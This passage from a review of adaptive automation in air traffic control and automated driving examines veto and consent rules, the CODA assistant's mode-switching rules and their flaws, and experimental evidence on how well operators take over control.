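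Operators could also use the Accept key before any veto, to start the automation without waiting for the countdown. The key would also record which changes operators agreed to and which went ahead without a response. In an experiment described at the end of this section, participants could click "Agree" or "Veto" after each decision by the machine, but "Agree" had no effect. They would have had more reason to click it if it had saved them time.

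### What should happen after a veto?

A veto does not change the condition that triggered the proposal. If the system starts helping when the workload reading passes 65, and the reading is 75 when the operator refuses, the reading will still be about 75 a moment later. A system that checks only the trigger will propose the same change again.

In the design where the system waits six seconds before giving ten seconds' notice, an operator who takes six seconds to veto gets a new notice every 12 seconds, or five a minute. If the operator has an 85 percent chance of vetoing each one in time, the chance of stopping all five is only 44 percent, so the change will probably go ahead against the operator's wishes within about a minute. The system has replaced oscillation between modes with a stream of notices, and an operator who is tired of refusing may turn it off.

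O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive systems work better when they follow the etiquette of a human crew. A colleague would not repeat an offer of help 12 seconds after you turned it down. After a veto, the system should wait a set time, perhaps five minutes, before trying the same change again. This wait works like a minimum dwell time, except that it blocks only the change the operator refused. If the controller refuses help with handoffs, the system could still offer to sort messages.

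The hold-back should end early if the situation changes substantially, because the operator refused help under the earlier conditions. A designer might allow a new proposal if the averaged reading rises 15 points above its value at the veto. A rise of two or three points should not be enough, since noise alone could cause it. The operator should also be able to end the hold-back by asking for help.

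Holding back an offer of help after an operator refuses it can also cause surprise. The operator may forget the refusal within five minutes and expect the automation to step in when traffic builds up. The display should therefore show that the offer is on hold and for how long. A veto of routine help should not stop the system from acting in an emergency that leaves no time for a new proposal.

Designers should also examine why operators veto mode changes. If operators veto most proposals of one kind, the threshold is probably too low or, as in Delft, the system is inferring their plans incorrectly. A system could raise the threshold automatically after repeated vetoes, but this would make its behavior harder for operators to predict. Reviewing the vetoes between shifts and announcing any new setting is safer.

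### Does silence mean agreement?

The main objection to a veto is that adaptive systems add automation when the operator is overloaded and least able to refuse it. An operator who does not respond may agree with the change, or may not have seen the notice, understood it, or had a hand free to respond.

The figures above show that an operator's silence can be weak evidence that they accept a mode change. Suppose the operator objects to 5 percent of proposed changes and the veto window lasts ten seconds. If the operator sees every notice and has a median response time of six seconds, silence reduces the chance that they object from 5 percent to 0.8 percent. If the operator misses 30 percent of notices and has a median response time of 12 seconds, silence reduces it only to 3.8 percent, so waiting provides little information about whether they object.

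One argument against consent is that it takes attention too. Operators have to act on every change they want, whereas with a veto they act only on the few they object to. For the Delft participants, clicks on proposals cancelled out the reduction in heading commands. Time pressure also weakened the judgement of Olson and Sarter's pilots under consent, so requiring approval does not solve the problem of overload.

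An operator who misses a request for consent also gets no help. Suppose an overloaded operator wants 95 of 100 proposed changes and objects to five. Under consent, an operator who misses 30 percent of the notices loses 28 or 29 wanted changes. With a ten-second veto window, about four of the five unwanted changes go ahead. Consent is therefore better only if an unwanted change does more than about eight times as much harm as losing a wanted one. This comparison somewhat favours consent, because it assumes that operators correctly judge every notice they see.

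In the extreme case, where the pilot has fainted, a system that waits for approval will do nothing. Vogl and colleagues prefer voluntary handoffs, but they cite the argument that forced handoffs can be a vital safety net when an operator is incapacitated or slow to respond.

These replies justify acting without an answer, but an operator who stays silent has not necessarily agreed. The system should act on silence only when the change would be acceptable even if the operator never saw the notice. Taking over routine handoffs for a few minutes usually meets this test, because the controller can reverse it. Sending an aircraft on a new route may not, so the system needs the controller's consent unless waiting would be more dangerous.

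The test leads to a different choice when the system returns work to the operator. An operator who misses the notice will not know that the task is theirs again, and nobody will be doing it. The automation should therefore keep the task until the operator accepts it. If it cannot continue, because a sensor has failed, for example, it needs a safe fallback, such as holding the current state and calling a colleague.

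### Letting the operator choose

Designers could avoid both approval and veto rules by letting operators choose the level of automation. IJtsma and colleagues suggest that such an adaptable system is a more realistic approach for air traffic control. The system does not have to guess what the operator intends.

But operators do not always choose well. *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 36 students picked out brief target lines and tones among longer ones. They could choose between four levels of help from a machine that was right 90 percent of the time. At the highest level, the machine decided and the student had three seconds to veto. The students spent 41 percent of their time at this level when they had two tasks and 30 percent when they had one. They moved towards management by exception when they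 were busier, as the pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey said they would.

In a second experiment, 32 other students had to stay at one level throughout. Thropp and colleagues found that these students generally told targets from non-targets better than those who could choose, perhaps because choosing took effort or because those who could choose did not recognise when they needed help. Because the groups were in separate experiments, other differences between them could also explain the gap.

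Among the students who could not choose, those with the veto did better than those who decided first and then saw the machine's answer. They averaged 2.27 against 1.77 on d′, a standard measure of how well someone separates targets from non-targets. But a machine that is right 90 percent of the time for both targets and non-targets scores about 2.56 on its own, so the vetoes seem to have made the results slightly worse. The task was simple and the students were novices, so these results are weak evidence about experts, who may know things that the machine does not.

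A busy operator has little attention to spare for decisions about mode changes, so some of those decisions could be made at a quieter time. When the controller reads, before the evening rush, which tasks the system is likely to take over, they could also approve some and rule out others. During the rush, the system would take over only the approved tasks, after giving notice and time to veto. A lack of response would then matter less, because the controller had already agreed to that type of change when they had time to think about it. They would still need the veto, since they cannot foresee every situation in which the trigger might fire.

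## How do the four safeguards work together in one system?

The safeguards act at different moments. Hysteresis and timers determine whether a mode changes, a preview warns the operator of the change, and a veto lets the operator stop what follows. CODA, the COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant, is an attempt to combine them in one system. The project ran from September 2023 to February 2026 under SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management. It is designed for en-route controllers, who handle aircraft between airports. Veyrié and colleagues published its mode rules in enough detail to trace a mode change from start to finish and find where the rules would fail.

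### What CODA may take over

CODA has three modes, which correspond to different answers to the question of consent or veto.

| Mode | What CODA does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Assigns every task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task | Must approve before CODA takes it |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking over a task | Can veto the takeover or reclaim the task |

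Veyrié and colleagues settled on three because more modes would be harder to keep track of, while two could not separate recommending from acting.

In every mode, CODA may handle only routine support tasks, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code (the four-digit number that identifies it on radar) and preparing its handover to the next sector. The controller always detects and resolves conflicts, handles emergencies, issues holding instructions and decides any change of heading, height or speed that keeps aircraft apart. CODA also does not act on any flight in a suspected conflict.

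Whether an action is eligible depends on why the controller would take it, which software cannot always determine. For example, CODA may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to separate two aircraft.

When an eligible task passes to CODA in the prototype, its card moves to CODA's side of the screen, with a notice, a reason for the move and a way to take the task back. CODA still gains no authority to issue clearances that separate aircraft.

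In *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues described an earlier stage of the design, when the team provisionally assumed that controllers could not override the system. Three former controllers told them that no two situations are the same and that CODA must not interfere with a controller's plan. The team also wanted CODA to avoid frequent mode changes, but noted that the maximum frequency still needed scientific backing.

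### The score and the four rules

CODA chooses its mode from three indices: traffic, task load and the controller's mental state. Each has a current value and a forecast, and each value is Low, Medium or High, which count as 1, 2 and 3. For mental state, High means that the controller has little capacity in reserve. The system takes a weighted average of the current value, X_c, and the forecast, X_p, for each index:

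S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p

The weights add up to 1. The overall score, S, is the highest of the three averages. If the mental-state estimate is missing or unreliable, the system uses only traffic and task load.

Veyrié and colleagues give the thresholds and timers only as symbols. The values in the next table and all other settings below are illustrative, including the equal weights of 0.5.

| Mode change | Score needed | For at least | Condition on the mental-state estimate |
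|---|---|---|---|
| Manual to Proactive-Light | 2.0 or more | 10 s | None |
| Proactive-Light to Proactive-Strong | 2.5 or more | 10 s | Must be reliable |
| Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light | 2.0 or less | 30 s | Change also happens if it becomes unreliable |
| Proactive-Light to Manual | 1.5 or less | 30 s | Change also happens if it becomes unreliable |

The estimate counts as reliable if the system's confidence in it reaches a set minimum, here 0.7. This is the confidence gate.

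The timers are persistence times because they start when the score crosses a threshold, although Veyrié and colleagues call them minimum dwell times. None of the four rules sets a true minimum dwell time.

### From rising traffic to a vetoed task

Veyrié and colleagues sketch an episode in which several new aircraft are due to enter a sector while two coordination tasks and one routine information task are pending. The version below adds times, values and a veto.

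| Time | Traffic (now, forecast) | Task load (now, forecast) | Mental state (now, forecast) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Low, Medium | Low, Low | Low, Low | 1.5 |
| 09:02 | Low, High | Low, Medium | Low, Low | 2.0 |
| 09:05 | High, High | Medium, High | Medium, High | 3.0 |

At 09:02 the forecast alone raises the score to 2.0, before any of the new aircraft arrive. Ten seconds later CODA enters Proactive-Light and recommends taking over the information task. The task's card moves to a position between the controller's column and CODA's, and the controller approves the recommendation.

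By 09:05 the aircraft have arrived. The score is 3.0, confidence in the mental-state estimate is 0.9, and after ten seconds CODA enters Proactive-Strong. The display signals the change. The controller can veto each task that CODA then tries to take, but not the mode.

At 09:05:20 CODA announces that it will take over a transponder code change for one flight in 15 seconds. The notice is meant to cover the same points as the earlier example and also identify the flight or task. The controller is still waiting for that flight's pilot to read back an earlier instruction and doesn't want another message to interfere. Eight seconds after the notice, the controller vetoes the takeover. The card returns to the controller's column, CODA cancels the action, and the log records the veto.

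CODA then announces the same kind of task for a second flight. The controller does not respond, so the task moves to CODA after 15 seconds. The controller can reclaim it until the commit point, when CODA starts to carry it out. After that, the controller has to correct any error through normal procedures.

### Testing the published rules

Veyrié and colleagues did not test their rules against awkward inputs. The following analysis does so on paper, using the illustrative settings above.

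At 09:12 the peak is passing. All the values are now Medium, except that the traffic forecast sits on the boundary between Medium and High. Each time the forecast crosses that boundary, the score moves between 2.0 and 2.5. These are the thresholds for leaving and entering Proactive-Strong, so the gap between them doesn't prevent mode changes. If the forecast crosses the boundary once a minute, CODA drops to Proactive-Light 30 seconds into each Medium minute and returns to Proactive-Strong ten seconds into each High minute, making 60 mode changes an hour. The timers would prevent these changes only if the forecast alternated faster.

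With equal weights, the score has only five possible values, from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.5, so a one-category change in one input can move it by 0.5. The gap between thresholds must therefore be more than 0.5, or more than the larger weight if the weights are unequal.

Lowering the threshold for leaving Proactive-Strong to 1.5 would require lowering the threshold for leaving Proactive-Light to 1.0, so that it remains the lower of the two. The score is the highest of three averages, so it reaches 1.0 only when all six values are Low, and in a busy sector CODA might not return to Manual for hours. Finer categories or hysteresis on the categories themselves would be better. For instance, the traffic forecast might become High above 14 aircraft and return to Medium only below 11.

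#### One high index is enough

Taking the highest average also makes CODA act more readily than described. In the episode Veyrié and colleagues present, CODA enters Proactive-Strong when traffic and task load are both high and a reliable estimate shows that the controller has little reserve. The formula requires only one high index and a reliable estimate, whatever its value. CODA could therefore take over work from a rested controller with few tasks because of traffic alone.

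The six values can combine in 729 ways. The score is at least 2.5 in 513 of them, but all three averages reach 2.5 in only 27. The combinations are not equally likely, so these counts don't show how often CODA would act, but they do show how much the formula differs from the description.

To make the 729 combinations easier to inspect, the team trained a decision tree, which could expose such gaps. The tree uses a chain of yes-or-no questions to recommend more automation, less automation or no change. The team also collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about what CODA should do in particular situations. Veyrié and colleagues also propose using the tree to explain mode changes to controllers. That is risky unless the tree agrees with the threshold rules, because a controller could otherwise see a reason that did not cause the change. Designers could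 check all 729 cases for disagreements in advance.

#### Help that lowers the task load

The task-load index can bring back the feedback loop described earlier. Suppose traffic and mental state are Medium but task load is High, and CODA takes over several tasks. If those tasks no longer count towards the load, the index falls to Medium, the score falls from 3.0 to 2.0, and 30 seconds later CODA returns to Proactive-Light. New tasks then need approval, the backlog grows, and the score rises again.

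The fix is to count every waiting task, whoever owns it. The mental-state index can't be corrected this way, because relieving people of work changes the mental state it measures. When traffic is the highest of the three measures, neither feedback loop matters, because CODA's help doesn't change traffic.

#### A gate without a timer

The confidence gate has a single threshold, and the score's timers don't apply to it. Suppose demand is high, the system checks its rules every two seconds, and confidence wavers between 0.68 and 0.72. CODA drops to Proactive-Light as soon as confidence falls to 0.68, and it can return as soon as confidence reaches 0.72, because the ten-second condition applies to the score, which has been high for minutes. The mode could change at every check, or 30 times a minute.

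Confidence may well waver in practice. According to CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out*, the system uses a wearable EEG headset and a skin-conductance sensor, and unreliable data remain a problem even with newer sensors.

The gate causes a different fault in the fourth rule, which moves CODA from Proactive-Light to Manual if the estimate "becomes" unavailable or unreliable. If "becomes" refers to a single event, losing the estimate causes one brief drop to Manual. If it refers to a lasting condition, high demand moves CODA to Proactive-Light after ten seconds, the next check returns it to Manual because the estimate is still missing, and the cycle repeats. With checks every two seconds, the mode would change ten times a minute. For a controller who wears no headset, this would continue for as long as demand stayed high.

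Veyrié and colleagues probably did not intend this. Elsewhere they write that without a reliable estimate CODA either goes no further than Proactive-Light or stays in Manual, depending on how the system's operator configures it. Either policy would be stable. To implement the first policy, designers should delete the condition from the fourth rule, and to implement the second, they should add it to the first rule so that CODA never leaves Manual without an estimate.

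The gate also needs its own hysteresis and timer. CODA might lose access to Proactive-Strong when confidence falls below 0.6 and regain it only after confidence has stayed above 0.8 for 30 seconds. A failed sensor does not mean the controller needs less help, so CODA could stop taking new tasks but finish those it holds. The four rules do not specify who owns these tasks when the mode drops.

#### After the controller refuses

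The mode rules do not account for refusals. After the veto at 09:05:28, the score is still 3.0 and the code change is still eligible, so CODA could announce the same takeover again. A controller can keep a particular flight in Manual, but that takes extra effort at a busy moment. The previous section's remedy, waiting before repeating a refused proposal, would fit here.

The same problem affects controllers who switch the whole system to Manual. The first rule makes no exception for modes the controller chose, so if demand has already been high for ten seconds, it brings back Proactive-Light at the next check. The harm is smaller because CODA can only recommend tasks in Proactive-Light, but the switch would reverse a decision the controller had just made.

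### What the controllers asked for

Veyrié and colleagues developed the design through three workshops at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse.

| Workshop | Expert controllers | Other participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, 3 hours | 4 | 3 student controllers | Which tasks CODA might support |
| July 2024, 2 hours | 2 | 2 engineering students | First prototype |
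| October 2024, 2 hours | 2 | None | Final prototype |

Researchers also attended each session as facilitators. All eight experts were instructors with more than 15 years' experience.

The first workshop covered the controllers' current work and its difficulties before automation, and participants had to name situations in which help would be unsafe. This made them less likely to simply endorse the project's idea. Participants in the second workshop supported keeping to three modes and asked for an explicit way to cancel a takeover.

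The timing figures come from the third. The prototype gave controllers five seconds to veto a takeover, which participants called much too short. They preferred ten seconds and thought 15 better still. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a five-second window missed most vetoes. They also wanted to take a task back if CODA had not started it, which led to the rule about the commit point.

For mode changes, the two controllers, both instructors, wanted a colour-coded time bar covering five or six minutes of past and future. They explained that changes five minutes ahead affect a controller's strategy and that three minutes was becoming uncomfortable. It is unclear from the published quotations whether they agreed on each point. Their discussion of a prototype gives reason to doubt the choice of five seconds, but two people's views cannot establish that 15 seconds or five minutes is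 right for controllers in general.

A five-minute preview would also be hard to deliver. The score already includes a forecast. If that forecast looks five minutes ahead, predicting the score five minutes from now requires forecasting traffic and tasks ten minutes ahead. According to CODA's newsletter, the project's first model was meant to list a controller's coming tasks in order, but it was not accurate enough because the team had too little data. Its replacement estimates how likely each type of task is in the next few minutes. That could support a preview such as "heavier coordination load expected", but not a reliable schedule of individual takeovers.

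Participants in the third workshop also complained that they could not see what CODA was doing, and they didn't want to lose time checking it. They asked for a symbol on the radar screen beside anything CODA had changed. They wanted a simple alert about their own mental state, such as "FATIGUE", with details only on request. They also suggested alerting a supervisor when a controller was overloaded, and using the system in moderation so that controllers kept their skills.

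Some of these requests conflict. A controller who doesn't want to check CODA needs clear notices, but the former controllers whom Marsman and colleagues consulted had warned against too many of them. Veyrié and colleagues responded with two layers, a short automatic cue and a fuller explanation on demand. They did not measure whether this helps controllers understand the system.

### What the simulation tested

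The project evaluated a simpler version of CODA in a separate simulation. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports that four controllers used it in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. They worked at a realistic control position and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots. Traffic built up steadily in one scenario, fell after a busy period in another, and stayed at a medium level except for two sharp peaks in a third.

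For technical reasons, the prototype allocated whole flights instead of individual tasks. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the higher level, CODA assigned selected flights to an AI assistant automatically, and the controller could take them back. A yellow circle marked the assistant's flights. The interface also displayed current and predicted traffic, task load and mental state, and explained why CODA had intervened.

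The team measured the controllers' state with physiological sensors, and used questionnaires for trust, acceptance and awareness of the situation. System logs supplied data on aircraft trajectories, safety and the number of instructions. Bonelli reports these results:

- Vigilance and situation awareness improved, and stress and fatigue fell.
- Mental workload did not change significantly, which the team attributed to the time needed to learn the system and the need to monitor the assistant's flights.
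- There were fewer conflicts between aircraft during peak traffic, and safety was unchanged in normal conditions.
- Efficiency improved slightly, but the number of aircraft the sector could handle did not measurably change.

The workload result matters most for adaptive automation, which is supposed to relieve a busy operator. The project's summary of its validation work, CODA (2025), differs by listing workload among the improvements, along with stress and fatigue. The summary also covers a concept workshop and a smaller simulation, which may explain the difference, but the improvement it lists should not be read as the result of the Madrid exercise.

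The simulation had four participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate change in workload, and the improvements are also uncertain. The team's explanation for the workload result is plausible, because a flight stays on the screen after it is handed over, and a controller who is still responsible for the sector will keep monitoring it. Automating single routine tasks might require less monitoring, but the prototype could not test this.

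The simulation tested approval before a change and taking control back after one. Its forecasts and explanations also provided a partial preview. Bonelli's presentation of the exercise describes no hysteresis, minimum dwell time or veto window, and at the higher level of autonomy the controller's remedy was to override a transfer that had already happened. The prototype's safeguards were tested together, so the results cannot separate the effect of being able to regain control from the effects of the forecasts, the explanations or the assistant's own work.

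## Is a quick override enough to keep an operator in control?

In CODA's simulation, controllers could override the assistant by taking a flight back. Johnson's review favoured quick overrides but did not measure how much difference they make.

Being in control can mean being able to intervene, knowing when to intervene, or performing well afterwards. A quick override provides only the ability to intervene. A driver whose brake pedal instantly disconnects the automation still has to notice the stopped lorry ahead and steer safely around it.

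Most experiments on this question involve driving. A conditionally automated car drives itself within set limits, and the driver may read or watch a film. When the car approaches a limit, it issues a take-over request. The time between the request and the limit is the *time budget*.

### How quickly do people take over?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from the request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The experiments yielded 520 average take-over times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

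Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment:

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Request instead of none | −0.58 s |
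| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer experiments. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers took longer to take over from the automation when they had more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can take over from how fast they want to. With time to spare, drivers check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. A long take-over time can therefore be a good sign, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that designers should not necessarily aim for a short one.

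Averages also hide the slow drivers, who matter most for safety. Experiments with a higher average usually had a wider spread too (correlation 0.82). Some drivers never responded, and the experimenters left them out, so the published averages are too low. Zhang and colleagues warned against using their results to set a safe time budget.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment that shows how much the spread in takeover times matters. Körber and colleagues (2016) gave drivers seven seconds to take over. Young drivers who were on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, about one in 60 would do nothing within seven seconds.

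Taking over just before the limit is also too late, because the driver still needs time to brake or change lanes. Liang and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Li and colleagues (2021), drivers needed at least four seconds between taking over and reaching the limit to keep collisions below a chosen rate. With a budget of seven seconds, a driver would have to take over within three, and about two thirds of the drivers in the example would take longer. This comparison is only rough because the two experiments used different situations.

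Almost all the evidence comes from simulators; only five of the experiments in the meta-analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues contrast these results with 1,143 take-overs reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. They attribute the shorter time to the use of real cars rather than simulators. But the manufacturers' drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, which could explain much of the difference.

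### Does the operator know when to act?

A take-over request tells the driver when to act. If the automation fails without recognising it, the operator has to work that out alone.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task that was partly or wholly done by an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. When the expert system failed, people with poorer awareness of the situation took longer to decide what to do. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it. The delay was in deciding, so a faster way to switch off the expert system would not have removed it.

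An operator who is watching a hazard may still fail to avoid it. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers must also understand that they need to act, which looking at the threat does not ensure.

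The crash rate could be lower on a public road, because some drivers on the test track may have assumed that the researchers would not let them have a real crash, and a driver might reasonably choose to run over a garbage bag. But these drivers already had their hands on the wheel, which is the fastest possible override, so the experiment is strong evidence that people who can intervene do not always do so.

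Supervising also makes people look away more. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested 91 students in a desktop driving simulator for less than three minutes each. While driving or supervising, the students also did a memory task on a laptop beside them. A fallen tree appeared on the road after about one minute, leaving roughly five seconds to respond, and a stalled motorcycle appeared after about two minutes, leaving roughly two seconds. In the groups that supervised, the automation drove straight at both obstacles without warning.

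The students who supervised looked away from the road more and failed to respond to the obstacles more often than those who drove themselves. Supervisors who kept a hand on the wheel were more likely to respond than those who did not. Each group had only about 13 students, and the researchers told them to do both tasks as well as they could without saying which mattered more. Real drivers would probably give the road more priority, but they might also become less attentive after months of successful trips.

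### How well do people perform after taking over?

Take-over time ends when the driver first deliberately moves the wheel or pedal, which Liang and colleagues define as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent. They distinguish this from physical readiness, such as having hands back on the wheel, which they regard as closer to a reflex. Neither measure covers what the driver does next.

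In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) observed drivers for the first minute after the automation switched off. The drivers travelled along a simulated motorway at about 70 miles an hour. In one drive, the automation repeatedly ran for six minutes, then switched off for one. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds.

The drivers had full authority over the car throughout, but in both drives they made few fine steering corrections for the first ten seconds. Then they made many more, and the car wandered more within its lane. Both measures settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at that speed has travelled more than a kilometre.

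Another interpretation of the first ten seconds is that drivers had little to correct, because the automation had left the car in the middle of the lane. The experiment also had no fully manual drive for comparison, so it could not show how much wandering is normal. Merat and colleagues report results for 37 of the 46 participants, but the statistics for the first minute imply that those analyses used only 20 to 26. The 40 seconds is therefore a rough estimate.

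Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers regained control better when they could predict the switch-off. Drivers on the six-minute schedule looked at the road more steadily and made more steering corrections, which the researchers saw as a sign of better control. But steering corrections also normally increase when driving gets harder, and lane position did not differ significantly between the two drives. The drives also differed in more than predictability, because in the other drive the automation always handed control to someone who had just been looking away.

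That second drive used adaptive automation triggered by the operator's state, and its rule returned control when the driver was looking away, which is the worst time to do so. The rule did teach people to look at the road, since around half had learned to keep the automation on by the third switch-off. But designers could get the same effect more safely by warning the driver first and switching the automation off only when the driver is looking ahead again.

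Drivers can respond to a handover quickly but poorly. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from a British driverless-car project, describes an earlier experiment by Merat and Jamson (2009) in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than when driving manually. The review attributes this to reduced awareness of the situation. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which a short time budget or high mental workload produced quick but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering.

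#### Steering that has changed in the meantime

Drivers can perform worse even when they know exactly what has changed. For *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) tested 22 drivers in a real car on a track. According to Kubota (2016), writing for Stanford University's news service, each run took about 15 seconds and consisted of a straight and a lane change, after which the car drove itself back to the start.

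After four normal runs, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1 for ten runs. The same turn of the steering wheel now turned the road wheels 7.5 times as far, which imitated the more sensitive steering that drivers feel at high speed. Drivers knew about the change beforehand and could try out the steering on the straight, but their steering still changed significantly. When the researchers restored the normal ratio for six final runs, the drivers turned the wheel too little. Changing the force needed to turn the wheel caused no such adjustment period.

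The experiment shows a limit to what an announcement can achieve, because the drivers understood the change but could adapt their movements only by steering. It does not show that handovers of this kind cause crashes, because none of the drivers missed the lane change and the change in steering was much larger than most drivers would meet.

The same could happen outside driving if a system's response to its controls changes while the automation is operating it. Suppose a plant operator takes back control of a valve after the pressure behind it has doubled. The usual adjustment will now have a larger effect, and even after reading the new pressure on a display, the operator may make the first few adjustments too large.

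### When does an override prevent harm?

Overrides can prevent harm. In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, 55 of the 76 drivers did not hit the object while looking at it. Most of the surprises in de Boer and Hurts's survey of pilots also ended harmlessly, probably because a normal flight usually leaves time to resolve them.

Success depends on noticing the problem, taking over in time and then performing well enough. Suppose an operator understands that they need to act in 70 percent of cases, takes over in time in 90 percent of those, and then performs well enough in 80 percent of the remainder. Multiplying the three gives the share of cases in which the override prevents harm:

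| Design | Understands | In time | Performs well | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Instant override | 70% | 100% | 80% | 56% |
| Better awareness | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Better recovery | 70% | 90% | 95% | 60% |

In this example, even a perfect override adds only six percentage points. But if a badly designed control required several menu steps and only 40 percent of operators managed to take over in time, the override would prevent harm in 22 percent of cases, and fixing the control would more than double that. A quick override is worth having, but once most operators can act in time, further speed adds little.

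The figures are invented, but a design team could measure all three in a simulator. The tests would need to include failures that come without a warning, because a warning makes a failure much easier to notice.

Some overrides require little of the operator afterwards. Pressing the stop button on a robot arm usually leaves it in a safe position, so the operator doesn't need to control it skilfully. The same is true when a controller takes back a transponder code change that CODA has not yet started. A car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight has no safe resting state, so whoever takes over must continue the task immediately.

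This suggests that the system should sometimes choose a safe fallback instead of handing over control. The model by Ríos Insua and colleagues, used earlier to forecast road conditions, also estimates the driver's state from signals such as gaze and head position. It predicts that state several steps ahead and can choose to drive, hand over control or stop the car. Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest one half as a natural probability threshold for a warning about the driver's state, because above it a bad state is more likely than a good one, but they say designers could be more demanding.

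A handover needs a much stricter threshold than one half. Suppose that handing over to an inattentive driver does 100 units of expected harm, handing over to an attentive one does 1, and an emergency stop does 10. If p is the probability that the driver is attentive, handing over is better only when

100(1 − p) + p < 10

This requires p to be above about 0.91. A safer way of stopping would raise the required probability. Ríos Insua and colleagues tested their approach in a simulated case study, with no human drivers, so it is unclear how accurately a car could estimate p.

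### How much warning should the driver get?

Experimenters often use a time budget of seven seconds. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers given seven seconds had low awareness of the situation, and an analysis suggesting that seven seconds may be too short for most drivers in real conditions. The budgets recommended in the experiments they list range from five to 15 seconds.

To find a general rule, Liang and colleagues divided the time budget into the take-over time and a buffer after it. Across ten studies, the take-over time averaged 2.65 seconds, and the buffer implied by the recommended budget averaged 6.00 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the take-over time.

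This average is weak support for a rule. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, or the only one. Those experimenters might have recommended longer budgets if they had tested them, so the average partly reflects the range they chose. One study recommended 15 seconds, far more than the others, and without it the average buffer falls to about 5.3 seconds.

A time budget can also be too long. Liang and colleagues describe a likely pattern in which results improve as the budget grows beyond the take-over time, level off, and then slowly decline. They give no numbers and call for experiments to measure the pattern. A driver who gets a request long before anything happens may take it for a false alarm. It is unclear where the decline begins. In one experiment with budgets from three to 60 seconds, the researchers considered ten seconds acceptable, but in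 another, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

They propose that the car predict each driver's take-over time and add a buffer, instead of giving everyone the same time budget. The prediction could draw on traffic, the driver's gaze and whether their hands are free. But if the buffer is added to an average, many drivers will get less than the full buffer. In the example above, drivers on the phone took an average of 3.66 seconds to take over. Adding four seconds gives a budget of about 7.7 seconds, and only 57 percent of those drivers would then have the full four seconds left. Giving 95 percent of them the full buffer would require a budget of about ten seconds.

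Even ten seconds might not be enough if drivers use part of any extra time to prepare, as Zhang and colleagues found. The predicted time that drivers need would then depend on the time budget that the prediction is supposed to set. Designers can handle this by testing the complete rule with its own budgets instead of predicting from experiments that used other budgets.

Drivers often used the extra time well, so it should improve their awareness before they take over, but it may help their steering less. In the experiments by Merat and colleagues and by Russell and colleagues, drivers settled down while they were steering, and a longer wait cannot replace that time spent steering. A car could instead return control gradually, for example by continuing to help keep the lane for the first half minute, so that the driver has time to adapt before depending entirely on their own steering.

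### Does practice or staying involved help?

Zhang and colleagues recommended preparing and training drivers to take over, because new kinds of take-over request seemed likely to bring only small improvements. Their strongest evidence was that drivers responded about one second faster to their second request. But that request often came in the same session as the first, sometimes in the same scenario, so drivers may have been expecting it. It is unknown whether the benefit would last until a rare request months later. The comparison also did not measure how well the drivers drove.

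Staying involved in the task affects recovery more directly. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) varied how much of a simulated control task the computer did. People performed best in normal operation when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered better from automation failures when they had been carrying out the actions themselves. This is the routine-failure trade-off described earlier, and it fits the 1996 finding that periods of manual monitoring helped people catch failures.

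Adaptive automation can provide this involvement by handing back parts of the task in quiet periods, but each return is itself a handover, with the difficulties described above. Ballas (1992) pointed out that this is a challenge for cockpit displays, because the pilot performs the task only intermittently and has to resume it each time. For the practice to be useful, the pilot should get the task back when a slow start does no harm.

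#### Making the automation the backup

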